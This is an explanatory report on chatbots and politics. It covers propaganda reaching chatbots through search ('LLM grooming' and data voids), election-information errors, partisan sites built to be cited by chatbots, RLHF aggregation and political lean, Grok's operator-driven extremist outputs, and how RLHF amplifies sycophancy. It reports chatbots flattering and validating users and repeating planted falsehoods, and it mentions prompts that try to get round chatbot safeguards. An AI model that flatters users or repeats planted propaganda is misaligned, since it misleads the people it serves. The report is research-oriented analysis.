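The best-known dispute about false claims reaching chatbots through search concerns the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. It suggested that Russia was "grooming" language models by publishing falsehoods in bulk so that models train on them or chatbots find them in a search. *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found little support for this. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), nearly all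 from Copilot, and only four of those 34 used the site to support a false claim.

The wording of the questions mattered a great deal. Each question produced 32 answers, which gives these rates:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Five from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Five on very specific claims found on Pravda sites | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

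An audit that used only the widely debunked claims would have found no Pravda citations. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the pattern to data voids, subjects on which little reliable text exists. Suppose a chatbot reads the first ten search results. Fifty propaganda pages may not appear among them if hundreds of newspapers have covered the claim, but three may be all the chatbot finds when asked about a supposed biological laboratory in Armenia that no newspaper has written about.

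Some NewsGuard questions are also more hostile than an ordinary user's. In an audit of pro-China claims, NewsGuard included one type of prompt that imitates a malign user trying to get around a chatbot's safeguards to create new falsehoods. Such prompts test whether a chatbot will help a propagandist, but the results are weak evidence of what a curious reader sees. Alyukov and colleagues also object that the March report did not include its full prompts or coding rules, and that it mixed answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

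The choice of questions explains at most part of the gap. Even if all 21 answers that supported falsehoods had come from the five questions borrowed from NewsGuard, the rate for those questions would be 13%, far below 33%. The rest must come from how the two teams counted, which chatbots they chose, when they tested them, or the NewsGuard questions that Alyukov and colleagues did not use. Thirteen questions are also a small sample, even when each is asked many times.

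Alyukov and colleagues' case against grooming also has a weakness. They reason that successful grooming would produce Pravda links across all kinds of questions. But a propagandist who understood search would concentrate on subjects that nobody else covers, which would produce exactly the pattern they found. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) argues NewsGuard's side in similar terms, describing propaganda that exploits gaps in online information. Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody can create such a gap on purpose. The two sides largely agree on the mechanism, but disagree about how often it happens and how much of it is deliberate. Neither the 33% nor the 5% estimates how often ordinary users meet Russian propaganda, because neither set of questions came from ordinary use.

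### Live search, refusals and the comparison with search engines

Web access also led chatbots to answer questions they would previously have refused. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims about news topics in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, refusals fell from 31% to zero. If all the other responses were correct rebuttals, the share of rebuttals rose from 51% to 65%. Among questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% (18 ÷ 69) to 35%, a smaller increase than the one across all responses. A refusal doesn't count as a false claim in such an audit, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know whether a rumor is true.

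That user would otherwise probably have used a search engine, so search is the natural baseline. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with search engines, using a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026. They took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the claim was true ("why did this happen?"). NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots, and NPR entered them into four search engines.

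On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it rejected the claim at the start, analyzed it correctly and reached the right conclusion. For example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russian shells hit a historic Ukrainian monastery. When the researchers asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it, all of them pointed out the false premise.

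To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the falsehood at all, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated it uncritically. This rule is generous to search engines, since one sound article at the bottom of the page is enough to pass, even if nobody clicks on it. The chatbots still failed less often, so they dampened state falsehoods compared with ordinary search.

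The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google disagreed with the method, arguing that the questions were rare and that many "failed" responses gave useful context. This objection is partly reasonable for muddled answers. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

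NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at rates largely similar to those in search results, so the chatbots' success seems to come from how they use pages rather than from finding better ones. When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, for example, ChatGPT gave an answer that included a note that the reported numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, has found with colleagues that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. Reliable text from pretraining can thus protect a model against unreliable text from search. Bad sources still do some harm, since Claude's failed answers contained state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones.

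This protection is weakest for rumors that no one has had time to check. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a fake video linked to Russia that accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct. The video appeared on October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims.

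### Partisan sites in election answers

Some publishers now write with chatbots in mind. During the 2026 midterm campaign, political groups ran websites that looked like local newspapers. NewsGuard tested how seven chatbots used twelve of these sites, six from each political side, and published the results in *Politico* on September 25. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. The text of 7.7% of the answers named no source other than a partisan site.

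ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8% (17 answers), and Grok the lowest, at 29.2% (7 answers), but these rates rest on only 24 answers per chatbot. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often, so the difference may come from the amount of available text rather than a preference in the models. The audit measured citations, not falsehoods, and a partisan site can report a candidate's position accurately. The analysts also based their prompts on material from these twelve sites instead of sampling questions at random.

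NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, because alarming audits help sell its $4.95-a-month browser extension, which displays its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. This is a reason to replicate the audits rather than dismiss their data, and other reporters found similar results. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, NPR's Huo (2026) reported that ChatGPT's responses picked up sites of unknown origin that targeted key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

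The clearest case of deliberate influence is the Ballot Brief, a site that Ben Torres Ezrick built with AI to influence what chatbots tell voters. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) draws on a *Washington Post* investigation of the site. In the newspaper's tests, ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established nonprofit voter guides, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. The case shows that one person can fill a data void in local politics, where few outlets cover each race, well enough to become a standard source, although Alyukov and colleagues had good reason in 2025 to doubt that this kind of grooming worked at scale.

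### Errors in voting information

Many wrong answers about elections don't come from propaganda. Voting rules, such as registration deadlines, differ by state and change between elections, so many web pages about them are out of date. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked the six models ordinary questions about voting in ten states, 29% of the English answers were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on past election cycles in 20% of its answers, and Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The same models did better with well-known false claims about fraud, most of which they refuted.

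A larger study covers the weeks before the vote. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, summarizes research that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned on 63 close races, with more than 150,000 answers from seven AI products. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a third audit, by the company Forum AI. Their figures look inconsistent until one compares what each counted:

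| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| The same answers | Outdated or inaccurate only | 12% |
| Gardner, October | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| The same answers | Could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a step | 5.9% |
| Bloomberg Government, May | At least one factual error, on any election question | Nearly 36% |

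The two teams got similar results, 12% and 13.9%, where they used similar definitions. This agreement is reassuring because their methods differed. The first team chose states with recent rule changes and disputes and mostly queried the models through developer interfaces, while the second used Google's most common suggested searches.

Both teams found that accuracy varied by chatbot. In June, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 64% of the time. In October, Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes NPR's November report on the study. OpenAI and Anthropic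 disputed parts of the findings.

Chatbots do even worse on questions that depend on an address. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a test in which the *Washington Post* had chatbots write 3,000 voter guides. The chatbots failed to identify the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, and when they did name one, it was wrong in 22% of cases, which leaves about 41% correct (0.52 × 0.78). False information in the guides usually came from AI-generated websites. Few voters were exposed to such errors, though, since 8% of US voters in a Pew survey that Wilkins cites had used a chatbot to look up election information.

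Chatbots also did worse in Spanish than in English. In the June test, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish answers. In the October study, which asked Spanish questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of the Spanish answers about voting were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

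## Fitting one model to people who disagree

A base model can imitate either political camp, but most companies offer all their users the same assistant. On political questions, the raters who guide its post-training often disagree. RLHF combines their choices into a single score for each answer, so the rule for combining them determines how the disagreement is resolved. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the choice of rule is usually treated as a technical detail.

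### From a narrow majority to near-uniformity

Most reward models follow the Bradley-Terry rule, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a numerical reward and assumes that the share of raters who prefer A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Solving for the difference gives ln(share preferring A ÷ share preferring B). If raters choose A 60% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.405. The gap is the same whether every rater leans slightly toward A or 60% of them are certain that A is better and the other 40% are certain that B is.

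Developers then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the best possible solution to this problem:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The number β (beta) sets how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the old model. Suppose the old model gave A and B equally often and β is 5. Then A becomes exp(5 × 0.405) ≈ 7.6 times as likely as B, so the new model gives A about 88% of the time and B, which 40% of raters preferred, about 12% of the time.

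| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the raters' split. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) that developers typically use settings equivalent to a β between 10 and 100. These settings amplify the majority preference beyond its share among the raters.

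Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the effect persists even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly. They call the extreme case "preference collapse." The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave A only 10% of the time, the same 60% majority and a β of 5 would raise A to 46%. The finished assistant therefore reflects the slants of both its training text and its raters.

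The formula describes training that runs to its optimum, and developers may stop earlier. It can also be useful for a model to favor the majority's answer more strongly than raters do. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in a data set that Slocum and colleagues used, and researchers attribute much of that to random error. If 80% of raters prefer the correct date of an election, the model should not give the wrong date 20% of the time, but the formula treats a minority's values the same way as its mistakes.

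### Why a mild answer can win

With more than two candidate answers, pooling people's preferences can favor one that few people love. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the Bradley-Terry method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) applied this result to RLHF where raters hold different values that the developer can't see.

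Suppose 55% of raters rank a sharply left-wing answer first, a mild one second and a sharply right-wing one last. The other 45% rank the mild answer first, the right-wing one second and the left-wing one last.

| Answer | Preferred to the first rival | Preferred to the second rival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 55% (mild) | 55% (right-wing) | 55% |
| Mild | 45% (left-wing) | 100% (right-wing) | 72.5% |
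| Right-wing | 45% (left-wing) | 0% (mild) | 22.5% |

The mild answer gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer the left-wing answer to it. The Borda count rewards broadly acceptable answers, and critics object that this favors bland answers over distinctive ones.

Small technical choices can reverse the result. Many developers first reduce each comparison to a majority verdict. In this example, the left-wing answer then ranks first because it wins both of its comparisons. It would also win if the right-wing answer had not been a candidate. Adding paraphrases of an existing answer can also change the rewards, and because a model generates the candidates, the number of paraphrases is largely accidental. Pooling can therefore tilt a model toward one group or flatten its answers into a mild compromise, and strong optimization then makes the model give the top-ranked answer more often.

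### Which way current models lean

An early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), compared models' answers with American opinion polls and found the models' answers both skewed and less varied. Training on human feedback seemed to move models further from public opinion, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 expressed more than 99% approval of President Joe Biden.

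Newer models still lean left on questionnaires, but the result depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models three standard tests, and all six came out left of center on each. The researchers then repeated 500 strongly partisan survey questions with an added sentence in which the asker identified as a conservative Republican. The share of questions on which a model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' fell from between 70% and 77% to between 14% and 43%. A progressive Democrat's introduction changed much less. The lean without any introduction is real, but it doesn't predict what a conservative user will read. (The next section covers agreement with the user.)

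The task also affects how one-sided a model's answers are. In June 2026 the *Washington Post* tested chatbot models with a limit of 30 words per answer. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its responses, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides more than 90% of the time. Both models had the same word limit, so the limit alone can't explain one-sided answers. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, according to the reprint in Jewish World Review.

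A study of longer texts, about Swedish politics, had different results. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that six models carried out 77 writing tasks on 107 issues, producing about 148,000 texts. The texts favored no single party and usually fell near the middle of the Swedish political spectrum. Those by Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, deviated clearly on migration, crime and gender.

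A model in the middle of one country's politics still holds a political position. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, had nine models react to 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries. Most models tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party. A score on the American left-right scale would not show this pattern.

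Ordinary readers also see a slant. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of them, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. These ratings don't measure accuracy, and an answer can seem slanted because the evidence favors one side.

### Softened political language

A model can report a party's position correctly and still make the party sound milder than it is. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash passages on party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, asked where each party stood, and had three smaller models judge the answers. The answers rarely praised or condemned a party, but 9% to 17% of them, depending on the judge, failed to preserve its rhetoric.

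In the German results, the differences between parties were largest for the far-right AfD and the left-wing Die Linke. Changing the label affected the center-left SPD least. When the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A," GPT softened the language less, and the AfD's scores improved most. This suggests the models were responding partly to the party's name. Peters and colleagues propose that models pull text toward a neutral style, so parties far from that style lose more of their character.

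The finding is tentative. In the Dutch results, the German pattern appeared only when the models answered in English, and it was half as strong. The judges agreed less about softening than about other forms of bias. The researchers had also intensified the parties' statements when rewriting them, so some of the softening may have brought the language closer to the originals.

The study also does not show that pooled ratings caused the softening, because developers also train models directly for neutrality. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the model for answers that don't reveal whether it is conservative or liberal. Such training can produce a mild style whatever the raters prefer.

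### Flattening and fragmentation can occur together

If everyone uses the same model, flattening works against fragmentation, because giving everyone the same mild answer leaves them with less to fight over. But if different groups use different models, the models can end up further apart than the groups are. Suppose two companies each train a model on their own customers' ratings, and 60% of the first company's customers prefer answer A, compared with 40% of the second's. With even starting odds and β = 5, the first company's model gives A 88% of the time and the second's gives it 12% of the time. Each model is more uniform than its users, and a gap of 20 percentage points between the two groups of customers has become a gap of about 77 points between their chatbots.

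Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports a similar result from a test by the research studio Convovo, which told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races and not to hedge. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. They agreed in less than 10% of races. Local politics made only a limited difference, as GPT still chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect ChatGPT. The instruction also removed the hedging that such models normally include, so the test is better evidence of the leaning behind a balanced answer than of what voters usually see.

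A chatbot may consistently recommend one side while describing the other politely. This could reduce hostility between the sides (affective polarization) without reducing the distance between their positions (ideological polarization).

### When the operator chooses a side: Grok in 2025

Like raters, a model's operator can bias it, by changing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On May 14, 2025, Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in public replies to unrelated questions. The next day, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts and tighten its review of changes.

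In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Adolf Hitler. xAI apologized on July 12 and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours, not the underlying language model. The update had restored old instructions telling Grok to be blunt even if this offended "politically correct" people, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging, humanlike way. According to xAI, these instructions made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread and reinforce any hate speech in them, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. The Decoder puts more blame on the company, attributing Grok's racist and antisemitic statements to deliberate neglect of safety guidelines combined with users' prompts. The two explanations are compatible, since the instructions let hostile users set the tone and the safeguards did not stop the result.

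In both incidents, amplification required no new training data and no change in the raters. The instructions supplied the topic in May, and in July they told the model to copy its surroundings, which included extremists.

Musk also changed Grok openly. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* recounts that in July 2025 Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the response idiotic and promised a fix. The next day, a new version named low birth rates instead. A *New York Times* comparison of the May and July versions found that answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions.

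Such changes did not make Grok consistently conservative. In Brookings' tests, it had moved right on one political quiz but still scored as an "establishment liberal" on another. *AI's Political Architecture*, by a co-author of the Stanford study, reports that Americans rated Grok the most left-wing of the models released by late summer 2025. By October 2026, Grok's forced choices were heavily Republican, perhaps partly because of its sources. In the Convovo test, its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts from X in 41%.

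### Will users sort themselves by party?

If chatbots have recognizable politics, people might choose one as they choose a partisan news channel. Brookings cites Stanford researchers who argue that users tend to prefer models that share their beliefs. Openly conservative chatbots already exist. Brookings tested one, Arya, from the social network Gab, and found it the most conservative of seven chatbots. It rated Republicans 70 and Democrats 20 on a 0-to-100 scale, while nearly all the others gave both parties 50 or declined to rate them.

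Companies have advertised partisan chatbots but struggled to make them reliably partisan. Arya gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of Brookings' questions when researchers repeated them. In the *Washington Post*'s later test, it gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder. Truth Search, from Donald Trump's network Truth Social, cited conservative outlets but still scored left of center, probably because it relies on the general-purpose search engine Perplexity. A company that builds on someone else's model or data inherits its political slant and has to counteract it.

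Evidence about demand is mixed. The Stanford co-author reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents did not seem to want chatbots that keep them in echo chambers, though what people tell a survey may differ from what they use. There is little public data on which chatbots each party's supporters use, so party sorting remains a prediction. Most people also have nonpolitical reasons to choose a chatbot, such as price or how well it writes code. Törnberg and Schimmel found that one sentence about the user's politics can move a mainstream model across the partisan midline, so a conservative who wants conservative answers may not need to switch chatbots. Sorting could therefore happen within a single product, where market shares would not reveal it.

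### Changing the raters or the mathematics

Brookings recommends recruiting raters from a wider range of political and demographic backgrounds. This can reduce a tilt, but under the formula even a small remaining imbalance can have a large effect. If a supposedly balanced pool splits 52% to 48% and β is 10, the model still gives the majority's answer 69% of the time.

Other proposals change the optimization. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty in two, so that developers can control the variety of answers and closeness to the starting model separately. In principle, this can reproduce the raters' proportions exactly. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, a setting between exact proportions and standard training worked best, because quality fell as variety increased. Xiao and colleagues' method brought two small models 29% and 41% closer to the preferences in their reward models.

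However, matching proportions is a questionable goal for a political chatbot. A model that gives one side's answer in 60% of conversations and the other side's in 40% represents the raters as a group, but each user may see only one side. On factual questions, it would also repeat the minority's errors about as often as raters made them.

Developers can also keep a record of the disagreement. *Distributional Preference Learning* proposes predicting a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range can indicate disagreement among raters. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that several answers to one prompt may be acceptable, and cites evidence that majority voting can underrepresent some social groups. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) proposes fitting models to individuals. In its example, 60% of a population prefer direct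 answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats, and training on their pooled preferences serves the 40% badly. Personalizing the style of an answer seems harmless, but personalizing political content would give each political camp a different account of events.

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, offers rules that allow several winners. A maximal lottery picks an option at random, with the odds set so that no other option would beat the pick more than half the time. This does not necessarily protect minorities. In the three-answer example above, the lottery would pick the left-wing answer every time, because a majority prefers that answer to each rival. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that such lotteries can favor models that serve some groups very badly, and developed a version with more reliable results across raters.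 The paper used this version to compare finished models, which is easier than training one.

### The labs' even-handedness tests

AI companies now test their own models for political bias, under some pressure from Washington. Fortune (2025) described Anthropic's test as coming amid the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI," and an executive order restricts federal purchases to models that show "ideological neutrality." Anthropic's test gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair written from opposing political perspectives, and checks whether the two answers are equally helpful. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. A Claude model graded the answers, although GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time. Anthropic published the prompts, so others can repeat the test.

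OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, in which each topic appears in five versions from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model grades the answers for faults such as presenting political opinions as its own, covering only one side or escalating the user's language. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors, and bias was greatest in answers to emotionally charged liberal questions. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That rate is low partly because few conversations involve politically slanted questions, and it would still mean up to 100,000 biased answers per billion. The test excludes web search, which can introduce partisan sources.

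Brookings objects that outsiders cannot tell whether companies could game their own tests, and calls for a shared standard with independent evaluation. A high score also reflects only what the test measures. For example, a model could do well on Anthropic's paired requests if it softened both parties' rhetoric equally. It could also do well if it argued skillfully for each side but recommended the same party's candidate to anyone who demanded a name.

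## Agreement with the user as a product of training

A chatbot can take a user's side for two reasons. Pretraining leads it to continue a text in keeping with how the text began. Post-training can add sycophancy, because if raters reward answers for siding with the user, the model learns to agree with users even when they are wrong.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined which answers human raters preferred. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. *ELEPHANT* (2025) reports that preference data used in post-training also implicitly reward "social sycophancy," which means protecting the user's self-image too much.

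The best-known failure began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

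### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy as the share of a model's answers that endorse the user's belief, across prompts in which that belief is false. They then work out when training raises this share. Under the RLHF formula in the previous section, training multiplies the old probability of each answer by a weight, exp(β × reward). From this they derive an exact result:

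change in agreement = covariance of agreement and weight ÷ average weight

Both the covariance and the average run over the answers of the starting model. The covariance is positive if answers that agree with the user tend to carry more weight than answers that correct the user. When every answer either agrees or corrects, the result becomes

change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (average weight of agreeing answers − average weight of correcting answers) ÷ average weight of all answers

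where p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree.

Suppose the starting model agrees with some false belief 30% of the time, and raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 60% of the time. The reward gap is then 0.405. With β = 5, an agreeing answer has a weight of 7.58 and a correction a weight of 1, so the average weight is 0.3 × 7.58 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.97. Training raises the rate of agreement by 0.3 × 0.7 × 6.58 ÷ 2.97, or about 46 percentage points, to about 76%, roughly 2.5 times the starting rate.

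When training is light (a small β), the change in agreement is roughly β × p × (1 − p) × the gap between the average rewards of the two kinds of answer. Agreement rises if agreeing answers earn a higher reward on average and falls if they earn a lower one. Shapira and colleagues call this the mean-gap condition.

Under heavy training, a developer who checks only average rewards can fail to see that agreement will increase, because an answer's weight grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, earns 2. Agreeing answers then earn only 0.2 on average, and training with β = 1 lowers the agreement rate from 30% to 21%. With heavier training, at β = 5, the charming answers receive most of the weight and the rate rises to 86%.

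The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief. Shapira and colleagues infer that training hardly moves a model that is confident of the facts regardless of what the user thinks. With the same reward gap of 0.405, the formula gives:

| Starting model agrees | After training, β = 5 | After training, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 96% |
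| 10% | 46% | 86% |
| 1% | 7% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 5% |

A model's confidence does protect it, but that confidence has to be very high to survive hard training. A model that agreed in one of every hundred answers before training ends up agreeing in more than a third of them at β = 10, which is at the low end of the range that Slocum and colleagues describe as typical. A model may be confident enough about well-documented facts, which would fit the finding by de la Fuente and colleagues that current models almost never affirm familiar falsehoods about elections. On contested political questions, a model has no such confidence because the training text supports several answers.

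Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the raters. It can come only from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, and it depends on how strongly raters prefer one answer as well as which one they prefer. If raters favor agreement 60% of the time in nine comparisons but only 1% of the time in a tenth, perhaps because the agreeing answer there is dangerous, the tenth outweighs the other nine and the average gap is slightly negative.

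To measure how often agreeing with a user's error earns a higher reward than correcting it, the team took factual quiz questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong guess or a challenge to a first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers earned more on average for 30% to 40% of the questions, and the correcting answers earned more for the rest.

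The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement with the user's error rose on questions with a positive gap and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment tests the mechanism on quiz questions, where a correction exists, but doesn't establish how large the gap is for political questions.

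### Confirming opposed camps at once

Bias toward one party and bias toward the user are different faults. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters can favor agreement with users on opposing sides of the same topic, so a reward model can learn to reward agreement even from data that cover both sides. If a supporter and an opponent of gun control each ask about a contested claim, and the numbers in the first example apply to both, the model agrees with each of them 76% of the time. An auditor who averaged the two sets of answers would find the model balanced.

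Whether a politically mixed panel of raters would help depends on why raters reward agreement. Some may prefer an answer because it feels supportive toward the user, even if they don't share the user's belief. Balancing the panel wouldn't change this, because conservative and liberal raters can both do it. Others may prefer answers that match their own opinions, and a balanced panel would cancel some of that bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Nobody has tested this yet, but ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are rating answers to their own prompts.

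Personal disputes are a cleaner test than politics of whether a model will agree with both sides, because a researcher can describe the same quarrel from each side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses the term "moral sycophancy" for a model taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is. If the model clears both people of blame for the same quarrel, its judgments are inconsistent, and a researcher can see this without deciding who was right.

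### Penalizing agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement:

penalty = (1 ÷ β) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers ÷ average weight of correcting answers)

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the example, the penalty is (1 ÷ 5) × ln(7.58) = 0.405, which cancels the raters' bias and leaves the model at its original 30%. Of all the models that meet this condition, the corrected one is closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so it should keep most of the other benefits.

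The correction has not been tried from start to finish, although Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The correction also leaves in place any tendency to agree that the model learned in pretraining. The harder problem is building a program that reliably detects agreement, because a model in training may learn to flatter users in ways the program misses. Developers also have to know which beliefs are false. They can do this for quiz questions but not for most disputes about abortion or taxes, where they would first have to decide what counts as a neutral answer.

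Instructions at the time of use can also help. Stanford Report's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* says researchers found that having a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. But *ELEPHANT* reports that some forms of social sycophancy are hard to remove with either prompting or further training.

### How often models side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. They used three collections of prompts:

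| Prompts | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for general advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
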